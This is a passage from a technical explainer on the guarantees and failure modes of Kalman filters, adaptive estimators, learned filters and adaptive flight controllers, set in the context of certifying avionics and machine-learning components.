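| 3 | 2.14 | 0.517 | 1.67 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.504 | 1.91 | 0.488 |
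| 5 | 2.01 | 0.501 | 1.98 | 0.497 |

By the fifth step the two filters are practically the same. TU Berlin's *Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE* explains that a designer can therefore use the limiting gain from the start and drop the covariance calculation from the flight software. Shimkin says that many applications do this, although it is slightly less accurate in the first few steps.

With a gain of 0.5, the error equation becomes

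$$e_k = 0.5\,e_{k-1} + 0.5\,w_k - 0.5\,v_k.$$

An initial error of 8 metres contributes 4 metres after one step, then 2, then 1. Its contribution keeps halving, but noise keeps the variance of the total error at about 1. The effect of a faulty reading also halves with each step. If one measurement is wrong by 10 metres, the estimate moves by 5, and that effect falls below 0.05 metres after seven more steps. The roll estimate in the previous section needed 190 readings to recover from a bad one because its gain kept shrinking as data accumulated.

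### How authorities approve navigation filters

None of this certifies a receiver, because the proofs concern a mathematical model and somebody has to show that the satellites, atmosphere and aircraft resemble it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about the filter's software. The output depends so heavily on the noise covariances that verifying the code is not enough, and engineers need a combination of mathematical demonstrations and tests. The paper comes from DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, and its contributors include engineers from Airbus, Thales, Safran and Renault.

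For satellite navigation, the tests come from DO-229, a standard for receivers that use a satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS). In an SBAS, ground stations at known positions measure the errors in the satellites' signals and broadcast corrections. The American SBAS is the Wide Area Augmentation System. CFI Notebook's *Wide Area Augmentation System*, a guide for flight instructors, says that its avionics must be certified under FAA technical standard order TSO-C145 or TSO-C146. Both orders rely on DO-229.

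According to Delseny and colleagues, DO-229 gives detailed recommendations on validation, down to the type and number of tests. These recommendations rely on precise statistical knowledge of the receiver's surroundings, including satellite positioning errors and ionospheric signal delay. The GlobalSpec catalogue entry lists mandatory appendices that specify the SBAS signal, the assumptions about GPS and a standard interference environment, so every manufacturer tests under the same assumed conditions.

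That entry also makes the precedent less direct, because the baseline algorithm in DO-229 is weighted least squares, which calculates each position from the current measurements alone. Kalman filters matter most when a manufacturer combines satellite signals with an inertial navigation system, which tracks motion using accelerometers and gyroscopes. Lee and O'Laughlin, in *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, describe how a group at RTCA, the American publisher of DO-229, worked on requirements and test procedures for such combinations. RTCA later added an appendix on these combined systems to DO-229.

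Pilots need to know how wrong a position could be, so the receiver also calculates a protection level, a distance that the true error should exceed only with a specified, very small probability. If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, it exceeds $5.33\,\sigma$ about once in ten million cases, so a $\sigma$ of 4 metres gives a protection level of about 21 metres. Each type of approach has an alert limit, and the crew may not use the guidance if the protection level exceeds it. Manufacturers cannot choose how to calculate the protection level. GlobalSpec reports that DO-401, a separate standard for newer equipment, mandates the methods for calculating SBAS-based protection levels.

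A protection level is safe only if $\sigma$ is not too small, so designers give the filter upper bounds on the errors instead of best guesses. In the random walk, suppose the designer assumes a measurement variance of 6 when the true one is 2. The predicted variance settles at 3, the gain at one third and the calculated variance at 2. The error equation gives a true error variance of 1.2. This is slightly worse than the optimum of 1, but the calculated variance is safe because it is larger than the true one. If the designer assumes too little noise, the calculated variance is too small, and this cannot be detected from the filter's own covariance.

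### What the innovations can reveal

The innovations give some protection against a wrong model or a broken sensor. If the model is right, they average zero, successive ones are uncorrelated, and their covariance is the known matrix $S$. In the random walk, $S$ is 4, so the standard deviation is 2 metres. A receiver might reject any measurement whose innovation exceeds three standard deviations, or 6 metres. With Gaussian noise, a healthy sensor would fail that check about once in 370 readings. For several measurements at once, engineers usually test the single number $\nu^T S^{-1}\nu$, which has a known distribution when the model is right and the sensors are working.

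A sudden jump of 20 metres fails the check immediately, but a slow fault is much harder to catch. Suppose a failing satellite adds 0.1 metres to the first measurement, 0.2 to the second, and so on. The filter follows the drift, and the average innovation settles at only $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ metres, a tenth of the innovation's standard deviation. After 100 readings the estimate is almost 10 metres out, while the filter still reports a standard deviation of 1 metre. Averaging those 100 innovations would reduce their noise to 0.2 metres, which is as large as the shift itself, so the fault would still be barely visible.

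Lee and O'Laughlin studied two questions, one of which was how well such combinations detect slowly growing errors. The patent *Integrated inertial/GPS navigation system* calls this contamination the principal problem of using Kalman filters to combine the two sources. It proposes analysing the differences between measurement and prediction over long intervals before correcting the inertial solution.

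A good inertial system makes this workable because it allows a much smaller process variance. With $q = 0.0002$ instead of 1, the gain in the example settles near 0.01, and the filter follows the satellite readings so slowly that the drift shows in the innovations. By about the 55th reading, when the estimate is wrong by little more than a metre, an innovation has an even chance of failing the three-standard-deviation check. The protection therefore comes more from the inertial system, a second source of information that does not share the satellite's fault, than from the filter.

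When the filter rejects a measurement, it sets the gain for that reading to zero. The gain then depends on the data, so the filter is no longer strictly linear. The table of gains is still valid for readings that pass, but the variance formula does not account for their having been selected for agreement with the prediction. A filter that has drifted far enough can also reject good measurements. A filter that runs on a real aircraft therefore needs evidence about its checks as well as the textbook proofs.

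That evidence still has gaps. Avionics have combined satellite and inertial navigation since the 1990s, yet *Overbounding GNSS/INS Integration with Unknown Gauss-Markov Error Parameters* (2020) notes that a rigorous assessment of the combination's integrity "still poses unanswered challenges". Integrity is how far a user can trust the position and the warnings about it. The paper deals with errors whose correlation over time the designer does not know exactly, a common departure from the assumptions in the table of guarantees.

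The satellite receiver is also not a precedent for adaptive software at level A, at least in en-route flight, terminal areas and non-precision approaches. An approval order based on an early edition of DO-229 classes the loss or corruption of position data in those phases as a major failure condition. Major failures correspond to level C, which is also EASA's 2024 limit for supervised learning.

### The argument by similarity

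Delseny and colleagues used the Kalman filter in what they call a similarity analysis. They looked for technology without machine learning that authorities had already certified and that raised some of the same difficulties, hoping to borrow the method. The filter is a plausible candidate because it makes a statistical estimate, its behaviour depends strongly on empirical data and on assumptions about the inputs, and it outputs a measure of how good that estimate is.

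The paper also makes clear how the filter differs from machine learning. The filter's input space is usually small, and it contains a physical model of the thing it tracks. By contrast, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studies a network that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. Each image has 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers, and the network has more than two million adjustable parameters. Physicists can write down an error model for a signal passing through the ionosphere, but nobody has one for everything a camera might see on a wet runway at dusk.

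The white paper's main caveat is that confidence in the navigation filter comes from DO-229, a standard written for one function, so applying the same approach to machine learning would mean writing a standard for each function. This could take considerable work, judging by satellite navigation alone. DO-316, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Global Positioning System/Aircraft Base Augmentation System*, covers receivers without ground or satellite augmentation, and DO-401 covers the newer equipment. DO-229 has been through repeated revisions, and GlobalSpec describes numerous clarifications of the requirements in the 2006 edition. The June 2020 edition is 540 pages long, according to *Source*, an anonymous set of notes on the standard.

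That effort makes sense for a function that many manufacturers build and that operates in the same physical environment everywhere, but less sense for a network that one company trains for one product. Delseny and colleagues suggest exploring "massive testing" on supercomputers as an alternative, which they say would be convincing only if the test data were representative. Their two other comparisons, with estimates of a program's longest running time and with complex commercial processors, also turned out to be hard to transfer.

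The white paper also covers only offline learning. It compares the filter with a frozen network, and the difficulty it identifies in both is statistical output, not change in service. The paper therefore does not directly support online learning. Extending the comparison to online learning may be defensible, because the filter does change its estimate in flight, but that requires a separate argument.

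### Learning, or a fixed rule with memory?

One objection is that the Kalman filter does not learn. Its matrices never change after approval, and it processes the millionth measurement by the same rule as the first. TU Berlin describes it in the steady state as a linear time-invariant system, the same category as the simple electronic filters that smooth a voltage. Its estimate depends on past measurements, much as the output of an autopilot that sums past errors depends on those errors, but the influence of old measurements fades. If two random-walk filters with completely different histories receive the same next 20 measurements, the gap between their estimates shrinks by a factor of about a million. On this view the filter belongs with the frozen models. EASA's definition of online learning supports this classification because it requires the model's parameters to change.

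The other answer is that the filter uses operational data to improve its knowledge of an unknown quantity, and that this is what learning means. Delseny and colleagues define online learning as learning that relies on data acquired during operation, without saying that the data must alter something called a parameter. The distinction between a state and a parameter is also partly a matter of labelling. Let the "state" be $b$, the roll acceleration per unit of aileron deflection. Set $F = 1$, $H = u$, $Q = 0$ and $R = 1$. With $P = 1/S$, where $S$ is now the sum of squared deflections, the filter's gain is

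$$K = \frac{P u}{u^2 P + 1} = \frac{u}{S + u^2},$$

which is exactly the recursive least squares update for the roll parameter. With $S = 9$ and $u = 1$ it gives the same gain of one tenth. The same code that tracks a position can therefore learn how an aircraft responds to its controls. If the second is learning, it is hard to explain why the first is not.

Both sides describe the mathematics correctly. An authority needs to know whether the evidence it approved still applies after an update, and does not have to settle which word to use. Asaadi and colleagues warn that online learning or adaptation in operation can invalidate a previously accepted assurance case, which is the structured argument for a system's safety. They think it makes more sense to update such arguments between missions. The argument for a linear filter with fixed settings needs no update, because it never depended on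 any particular estimate.

The roll parameter has only some of that advantage. The matrix $H$ is now the aileron deflection, which the pilot or autopilot chooses in response to how the aircraft moves, so nobody can compute the gains beforehand. The convergence theorem also no longer applies as stated, because it requires constant matrices. On a long straight flight, $u$ stays near zero, so the measurements carry almost no information about $b$. An engineer can still prove useful results, but must make assumptions about how the aircraft will fly.

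A filter can go further and learn the gain itself. *Interpretable Gradient Descent for Kalman Gain* (2025) studies a filter that does not calculate its gain from known noise covariances but gradually adjusts it in the direction that reduces the size of the innovations. It examines the conditions under which the gain converges to the Kalman gain as time goes to infinity. This is learning by almost any definition, because the rule for handling a measurement changes. Convergence in the limit would not satisfy an authority, because the aircraft also has to fly with every gain along the way. In the random walk, old errors are multiplied by $1 - K$ at each step. They die away for any gain between 0 and 2, but at a gain of 2.1 they grow by a tenth every step. A developer would have to prove that the learner always keeps the gain within the safe range, or put limits on the gain that do not depend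 on the learner.

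## Where the guarantees of recursive estimators stop

A Kalman filter calculates its error variance from the model and the designer's settings, without comparing the result with the actual error. If the model is wrong, the arithmetic still works and the reported variance still looks reasonable. How far the reported variance is from the real one depends on which assumption has failed.

### One wrong setting

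Take the random walk from the previous section, with process variance $q = 1$ and measurement variance $r = 2$. Suppose the designer thinks the quantity is constant and sets the process variance to 0. Each reading then adds $1/r$ to the inverse of the reported variance, so a filter that starts with no information reports

$$P_n = \frac{r}{n} = \frac{2}{100} = 0.02$$

after 100 readings. Its gain is $1/n$, and its estimate is the plain average of all the readings.

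But the quantity has been moving all along. The disturbance $w_j$ shifts $x$ from step $j$ onwards, so the $j-1$ earlier readings do not contain it, and the average misses a fraction $(j-1)/n$ of it. The error is therefore

$$e_n = \sum_{j=2}^{n} \frac{j-1}{n}\,w_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i .$$

The noise values are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_n) = \frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n}\,q + \frac{r}{n} = 32.84 + 0.02 \approx 33.$$

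The filter's reported standard deviation is 14 centimetres, but the real one is 5.7 metres. A protection level of 5.33 reported standard deviations would be 75 centimetres, and the true error would exceed it about nine times in ten instead of once in ten million.

Engineers say a filter diverges when its reported covariance stays small while the true error becomes far larger, often without limit. *On the Effects of Modeling Errors on Distributed Continuous-time Filtering* (2024) proves a general version for networks of cooperating filters. If some motion neither grows nor dies away, and the designer assigns it no process noise although real disturbances reach it, the true error covariance grows without bound, even though the filter's own performance figure may converge.

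The usual remedy is to assume more process noise than seems necessary. The next table compares four settings on the same random walk, whose true process variance is 1.

| Assumed process variance | Gain | Reported error variance | True error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (after 100 steps) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 33, still growing |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 1.23 |

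Assuming four times too much noise raises the true variance by 23%, and the reported variance is larger than the true one. Assuming a hundred times too little noise makes the reported variance almost fifty times too small. For a linear filter with the correct $F$ and $H$, if the designer overstates both noise covariances and the starting covariance, the reported covariance is provably never smaller than the true one. In service, a larger reported variance means a larger protection level, so crews will have to abandon some approaches that would have been safe.

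### When the model itself is wrong

Inflated noise gives no such guarantee if the dynamics are wrong. Suppose the true coefficient is $a = 1$ and the designer uses 0.99. The error equation then gains a term $0.01\,x$, so the error depends on the altitude. With $q = 1$ and $r = 2$, the average error settles at about 1% of the altitude, which is 3 metres at 300 metres and 100 metres at 10,000 metres. One analysis therefore no longer covers every value of the estimate. When any part of the model may be wrong, the real system almost always has to be stable by itself for the error to stay bounded, and an aircraft's position is not stable.

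Even with a correct model, a filter cannot estimate some quantities, such as the constant altimeter bias from the previous section. If the designer starts the filter with a large bias variance, the reported variance stays large, which correctly shows that the bias is unknown. But if the designer enters a small variance from an optimistic data sheet, the filter will report a small variance for the rest of the flight, whatever the actual bias is.

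Even when a model passes the formal test of observability, the measurements may not be enough to estimate every state well. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) proves that three measured series determine the sizes of all nine groups in a model of COVID-19 in Italy. But the measurements carry too little information about the number of recovered people to appreciably correct an initial error in it. The paper takes the starting value from surveillance data and relies on the model to compute later values.

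Outliers break the assumption of Gaussian noise. Suppose one reading in a hundred has a standard deviation of 100 metres, and the others behave as before. The overall measurement variance is then about 102, and the best linear filter lowers its gain to 0.09 and has an error variance of 9.6. The guarantee that no linear estimator does better still holds, but it is of little use because a nonlinear filter that recognised the outliers would keep the error variance close to 1.

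Correlated noise makes a filter count the same information repeatedly. For a parked aircraft, where averaging is correct, 100 independent readings with variance 2 give an error variance of 0.02. If successive measurement errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance is actually 0.34, which is 17 times larger. A designer can add the correlated error to the state and estimate it too, but this requires a good description of how the correlation fades over time.

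### What robust filters and innovation tests cost

An H-infinity filter drops the noise statistics and limits the damage from any disturbance. For the random walk it guarantees that

$$\sum_k e_k^2 \le \gamma^2 \left( \frac{e_0^2}{P_0} + \sum_k \frac{w_k^2}{q} + \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{r} \right)$$

for every possible sequence of disturbances. Over a long run, no filter can achieve a $\gamma^2$ below 2 here. The filter that achieves 2 has a gain of 1, so it simply passes on the latest reading. When the noise does behave as assumed, its error variance is 2, twice that of the Kalman filter. Designers usually accept a larger $\gamma$ for better average accuracy. The guarantee also limits a total, so it does not give the probability that the error exceeds some distance at a given moment, which is what a protection level requires.

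Other robust filters keep the statistics but give less weight to surprising readings. These work well against isolated outliers but are risky when there is a real, sudden change, which at first looks exactly like a run of outliers. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) warns that a filter can diverge if it underestimates its own error, and tests robust filters for this in simulation.

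Tests on the innovations have the same weakness. In the averaging filter above, the next innovation has a variance of about 36, while the filter predicts 2.02. A monitor would soon detect the discrepancy. But if the filter rejects every innovation more than three predicted standard deviations from zero, it will reject that reading with a probability of almost one half, even though the sensor is working correctly.

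JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes how such a test contributed to the loss of a satellite. Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory, measured its rotation with gyroscopes, and a Kalman filter used a star tracker to estimate their bias. On 26 March 2016, after a planned turn, the filter restarted with a deliberately high gain so that observations could resume quickly. The bias estimate jumped, as it had after earlier turns, but this time the star tracker apparently stopped providing data before the estimate could be corrected. The estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was not rotating, but the control system calculated that it was and started turning it to compensate.

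At that rate, the calculated attitude drifts a degree from the true one in less than three minutes. According to JAXA's reconstruction, the star tracker resumed stable tracking about four minutes after the restart. Its readings were correct, but the software rejected all of them because they differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. The designers chose this rule because star-tracker readings are sometimes noisy and the gyroscopes were comparatively accurate. Hitomi also carried a sun sensor that could have exposed the rotation, but the software did not use it to determine attitude. A later error in the thruster settings probably sped up the slow rotation enough to tear off the solar panels.

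### Why the extended Kalman filter has only local guarantees

Many measurements are not linear in the state. The distance to a beacon, for example, depends on position through a square root. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) handles a nonlinear motion model $f$ and measurement model $h$ by replacing each with a linear approximation at the current estimate. The matrices $F$ and $H$ become the slopes of $f$ and $h$ at that estimate, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

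This works if the estimate is close to the truth. Suppose a helicopter hovers at a known height of 400 metres, 300 metres east of a beacon, so that the measured distance is 500 metres. The filter starts with an estimate of 100 metres west, where it predicts a distance of 412 metres. The measured distance is larger, and at the estimate the distance increases to the west, so the filter moves its estimate further west. With modest gains it settles near 300 metres west. The predicted distance there is also 500 metres, so the innovations average zero and no innovation test can detect the 600-metre error.

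The gains and the reported covariance depend on the slopes, which depend on the estimate, so nobody can compute the gains before the flight. Karvonen, Bonnabel and colleagues write in *On Stability of a Class of Filters for Non-Linear Stochastic Systems* that the covariance is difficult or impossible to anticipate for most nonlinear models.

The best-known stability theorem comes from Reif, Günther and colleagues (1999), in *Stochastic stability of the discrete-time extended Kalman filter*. The epidemic paper restates it for linear measurements. Let $e_k$ be the error of the prediction at step $k$, and suppose that

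- the reported covariance always stays between two positive limits, $\underline{p}\,I \le P_k^- \le \bar p\,I$;
- the slopes $F_k$ and the matrix $H$ are bounded, and $F_k$ is always invertible;
- the straight-line approximation is wrong by at most $\kappa\,\|e\|^2$ whenever the error $\|e\|$ is within some radius.

Then there are positive numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ such that, if the initial error is at most $\epsilon$ and the trace of each noise covariance is at most $\delta$,

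$$E\,\|e_k\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\bar p}{\underline{p}}\,\vartheta^k\,E\,\|e_0\|^2 + \frac{\nu}{1-\vartheta}, \qquad 0 < \vartheta < 1 .$$

The effect of the initial error fades, but noise leaves a bounded error. *Convergence of the extended Kalman filter with small and state-dependent noise* (2025) also proves that the initial error decays exponentially when the noise is small enough.

The conditions behind these guarantees are a problem for certification. The first concerns a covariance that depends on data from the flight. Karvonen and Särkkä (2016), in *Fourier–Hermite Series for Stochastic Stability Analysis of Non-Linear Kalman Filters*, call such assumptions "rarely verifiable" and object that engineers can assess stability only after the filter has run. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, even then, satisfying the conditions on one trajectory does not establish a bound on the average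 over all trajectories. The epidemic paper nevertheless checks several of its conditions numerically along a single 150-day trajectory.

*Inverse Extended Kalman Filter* (2022) notes that the guarantee also fails if the error exceeds its bound at any instant. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so this can happen at any step. If the chance were one in a billion per update, a filter running ten times a second would exceed the bound with a probability of $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, far above the $10^{-7}$ that aviation allows for a hazardous failure. Exceeding the bound invalidates the proof but does not necessarily make the filter unstable. The same paper reports that in practice the filter stayed stable for much larger errors than the theory permits. Engineers who trust an EKF are therefore relying mostly on simulation and flight experience.

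Some nonlinear filters have error bounds that an engineer can calculate before running them. Karvonen and colleagues prove such bounds for a broad class that includes the EKF, and give three kinds of model that meet their conditions. They call their assumptions "extremely restrictive". The measurements must be linear, which excludes the beacon, and a proof often requires inflated process noise.

### From states to parameters

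An EKF can estimate constants as well as track positions. *Extended Kalman Filtering for Recursive Online Discrete-Time Inverse Optimal Control* (2024) uses one to estimate unknown parameters of another controller's objective. Because these parameters are constant, several of the 1999 theorem's conditions hold automatically. Most of the others require the data to contain enough information about every parameter.

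The same requirement appears in recursive least squares. Recall the roll parameter $b$, with roll acceleration $y = bu$ for an aileron deflection $u$. Ordinary least squares weights all readings equally, so its gain shrinks and it eventually stops responding to damage or a change in loading. This is the averaging filter's problem again. The standard cure is a forgetting factor $\lambda$, slightly below 1, which multiplies the weight of every old reading at each step:

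$$S_n = \lambda S_{n-1} + u_n^2, \qquad b_n = b_{n-1} + \frac{u_n}{S_n}\,(y_n - b_{n-1}u_n).$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a steady deflection of 1, $S$ settles at $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ and the gain at 0.05. Forgetting also speeds up recovery from bad data. The roll estimate that needed 190 good readings to recover from one faulty acceleration would need only 46.

On a long straight flight, though, $u$ is close to zero. Forgetting continues while nothing new comes in, so $S$ shrinks by 5% per step and the covariance $P = 1/S$ grows:

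$$\frac{P_{100}}{P_0} = 0.95^{-100} \approx 169 .$$

Engineers call this covariance wind-up. Starting from $S = 20$, the covariance rises from 0.05 to about 8.4, and the next reading with a deflection of 1 has a gain of 0.90 instead of 0.05. Suppose that reading is the faulty acceleration of 12 from the earlier example, when $b$ stands at 1.95. It moves the estimate by 9, compared with 0.5 before the quiet period. If the quiet continues for about 1,800 readings, or three minutes at ten readings per second, the covariance exceeds the largest number that single-precision arithmetic can represent.

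The condition that rules this out is persistence of excitation. Write $\phi_i$ for the row of inputs that multiplies the parameters at step $i$. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) defines the inputs as persistently exciting if there are a window length $N$ and positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that, for every starting step $j$,

$$\alpha I \;\le\; \sum_{i=j}^{j+N} \phi_i^T \phi_i \;\le\; \beta I .$$

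For the single roll parameter, the lower limit means that the squared deflections in every window add up to at least $\alpha$. Each reading in the window retains at least $\lambda^N$ of its weight, so $P$ cannot exceed $1/(\lambda^N\alpha)$. If every 20 successive readings include one deflection of 1, the upper limit on $P$ is about 2.65.

With several parameters, moving the controls frequently is not enough to identify each one. Suppose the rudder also affects roll, with coefficient $c$, and the pilot always moves the rudder by 0.3 times the aileron deflection. The data then determine only $b + 0.3c$, so the true values $b = 2$ and $c = 1$ fit no better than $b = 1.7$ and $c = 2$. The wrong pair predicts roll perfectly while the pilot keeps to this ratio, but its predictions are wrong when the pilot uses the rudder alone.

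According to *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020), exponential forgetting behaves well under persistence of excitation, but its stability is difficult to guarantee otherwise. Persistence of excitation depends on how people will fly the aircraft, so no developer can prove it in advance. The system could add small deliberate control movements to keep the data informative, but these would reduce comfort and increase wear. It could instead stop learning when the data are uninformative, but it would need a test to detect this.

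*SIFt-RLS* (2024) forgets old information only in the directions where new information arrives. In the rudder example, the filter would keep updating $b + 0.3c$ and leave its estimates of other combinations alone. That prevents wind-up, but if the rudder's effect changes without showing up in the data, the filter keeps the old value and the old confidence in it. Once a controller acts on a wrong parameter, the error also affects the data it learns from next, and adaptive flight controllers have had trouble with this.

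### Filters that learn their own noise settings

If wrong noise settings cause divergence, it seems natural to let the filter learn the right ones from its innovations. Consider the random walk with a fixed gain of 0.5. For any true $q$ and $r$, the error variance is $(q+r)/3$, and the innovation variance is

$$\frac{q+r}{3} + q + r = \frac{4}{3}\,(q+r).$$

With $q = 1$ and $r = 2$ this gives the expected 4, but so does $q = 2$ and $r = 1$, for which the best gain is 0.73. The size of the innovations alone therefore cannot distinguish a rapidly changing quantity from a noisy sensor. The correlation between successive innovations can, since it is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. An estimated correlation has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, so detecting 0.25 at three standard errors takes about 144 readings, during which the filter runs on the wrong setting.

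Rejecting outliers also biases the learning. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) gives a formula for how much lower the variance of the accepted innovations is than that of the full set, even if the model is perfect. For a one-dimensional measurement, the variance is 2.7% too low with a limit of three standard deviations and 23% too low with a limit of two. A filter that tunes itself on accepted data therefore underestimates the measurement noise. It then predicts smaller innovations, tightens its test and rejects more good readings. The paper also derives a correction factor, which keeps the learned noise close to its true value in a tracking simulation.

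Adaptive filters have proofs, but only of limited properties. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Streamflow Models with Application to the Camastra Basin* (2026) learns the process noise of a river model and proves that the filter's corrected estimate is unbiased once the filter reaches a steady state. An unbiased estimate is right on average but can still be too low on a particular day. *An Exponentially stable Extended Kalman Filter with Estimate dependent Process noise Covariance* (2026) recalculates the process noise from the current estimate and proves a bound on the mean squared error, but assumes that the measurement noise is known.

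### Filters with neural components

KalmanNet replaces the gain calculation with a neural network that has memory. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) explains that developers train the network on examples with known states and that the method needs no noise covariances. The filter also no longer calculates a covariance for its estimate. This is a serious loss for navigation, because without that covariance there is no basis for a protection level.

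Later designs restore the covariance, with mixed success. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) is nearly as accurate as the optimal filter when the measurement noise differs from the training noise, but its learned covariances do not always match the actual errors. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) is designed to give calibrated uncertainty when the physical model is incomplete and the noise is unknown. One simulated test deliberately gives the filters a process variance ten times too small and a measurement variance that leaves out the outliers.

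Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Schur-Neural KF*, prove more because they restrict what the network can change. Their filter keeps the EKF's prediction step. The network adjusts the assumed covariance between state and measurement, and a factor of the measurement noise covariance, in a form that always yields a valid joint covariance. The gain then follows from the usual formula. They prove that a measurement never increases the reported uncertainty, and that

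$$\bigl\| (P^-)^{-1/2} K\nu \bigr\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\nu^T S^{-1}\nu}\,.$$

For one variable, this means an innovation of three standard deviations can move the estimate by at most three predicted standard deviations. A network that outputs the gain directly has no such limit. In Kim and colleagues' example, where the predicted and measurement variances are both 1, a learned gain of $k$ gives a reported variance of $1 - 2k + 2k^2$, so a gain of 3 would raise the variance from 1 to 13.

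The bound is relative to the filter's own $S$, part of which the network supplies, so it does not ensure that the reported uncertainty matches the real error. The proof that the filter stays close to an ordinary EKF also covers only a finite number of steps. Evidence of accuracy comes from two simulated tasks. In one, the filter rejected faulty sensor readings better than the other filters compared.

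A bound on the actual error is possible under different assumptions. In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026) train networks to reconstruct the state of a nonlinear system from its measurements. They bound the estimation error using neural network verification, which computes limits on a network's output over a region of inputs. The bound holds within the chosen region and for bounded measurement noise.

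Kim and colleagues prove that the covariance is valid for any corrections the network might output, so that result would still hold if the network's weights kept changing in service, as would the limit on each correction. But the verified error bound applies to only one set of weights, so the developer would have to recompute it after every update.

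## What adaptive flight control proved and where it failed

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it moves the control surfaces, so its mistakes affect the data it learns from next. This makes adaptive control the hardest test of whether a developer can prove in advance how a learning system will behave. Such proofs exist. Several aircraft have flown with adaptive controllers, and one of those aircraft broke up in the air.

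### A stability proof for one parameter

Let $x$ be an unwanted motion, such as a roll rate that should be zero, and suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u,$$

where $u$ is the control action. The coefficient $a$ is unknown, perhaps because of damage, and if it is positive the motion grows by itself. The controller applies $u = -kx$, which gives $dx/dt = (a-k)x$, so the motion dies away once $k$ is larger than $a$. Since nobody knows $a$, the controller keeps raising $k$ as long as any motion remains:

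$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma x^2.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning.

This is the simplest case of model-reference adaptive control. The designer specifies a reference model, which computes how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot's commands. The controller changes each parameter in proportion to the difference between the real and ideal responses, multiplied by the signal that the parameter acts on. Here the ideal response is no motion, so both factors are $x$.

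To prove that such a loop is stable, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy. It is zero at one chosen condition, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves, so the system cannot run away. For this loop, pick any number $k^*$ larger than $a$ and let

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-k^*)x^2 = -(k^*-a)\,x^2 \le 0.$$

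$V$ cannot rise, so $x$ and $k$ stay bounded. Since $V$ also cannot fall below zero, the integral of $x^2$ over all time is finite. Barbalat's lemma, a standard tool in the field (Lavretsky, *Adaptive Control*, 2024), then shows that $x$ goes to zero. The controller never uses $k^*$, so the designer doesn't need to know it, and the proof holds for every $a$, every starting motion and every learning speed.

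The same algebra shows that $(k-a)^2 + \gamma x^2$ stays constant. With $a = 1$, $\gamma = 1$, $k$ starting at 0 and $x$ at 1, the motion therefore peaks at 1.41 and $k$ ends at 2.41. If $x$ starts at 10, $k$ ends at about 11. The gain $k$ does not converge to $a$ in either case. It stops at whatever value ended the motion, because an aircraft that has stopped rolling supplies no more data (persistence of excitation fails). The proof also assumes that the designer knows which direction the control acts in. If damage reversed that direction, raising $k$ would make the motion grow faster.

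### How a steady disturbance defeats the proof

Now add a constant disturbance $d$, such as the rolling effect of unevenly loaded fuel, so that $dx/dt = (a-k)x + d$. The gain can no longer settle. If it settled above $a$, the motion would settle at $d/(k-a)$, which is not zero, and $x^2$ would keep adding to $k$. If it settled at $a$ or below, the motion would not die away at all. So $k$ grows forever. Once it is well above $a$, substituting $x \approx d/(k-a)$ into the learning rule and integrating gives

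$$k \approx a + (3\gamma d^2 t)^{1/3}.$$

In theory this does no harm, because a higher gain only makes the motion smaller, but a real control system always has some delay. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, $a = 1$ and a constant gain, the loop is stable only up to $k = 15.1$. The next table follows the formula for $\gamma = 1$ and $d = 1$.

| Time | Gain | Remaining motion | Factor by which the gain could still rise |
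|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6.6 | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| 5 minutes | 10.7 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 10 minutes | 13.2 | 0.08 | 1.15 |
| 15.5 minutes | 15.1 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Anyone who monitored only the motion would see the controller improve for a quarter of an hour and then go unstable. It would not recover, because the rule can only raise $k$, and the growing oscillation raises it faster. A smaller disturbance delays the instability but does not prevent it, and halving $d$ quadruples the time it takes.

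### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had stability proofs for several families of adaptive controller. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed how little these proofs applied to real machines. They all assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which fixes how far its response lags behind rapid inputs. But real actuators, sensors and flexible structures add lag that no model fully describes.

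Their example is small enough to check by hand. In control notation, where $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time, the plant is

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\;u.$$

The designer knows only the first factor, which is stable with any amount of negative feedback. The second factor, the unmodelled dynamics, dies away in about a fifteenth of a second, but it makes the loop unstable at constant feedback gains above about 17, well above the controller's starting gain of 0.65.

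| Command | Disturbance added to the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Parameters grow, then violent instability |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | None | No instability |
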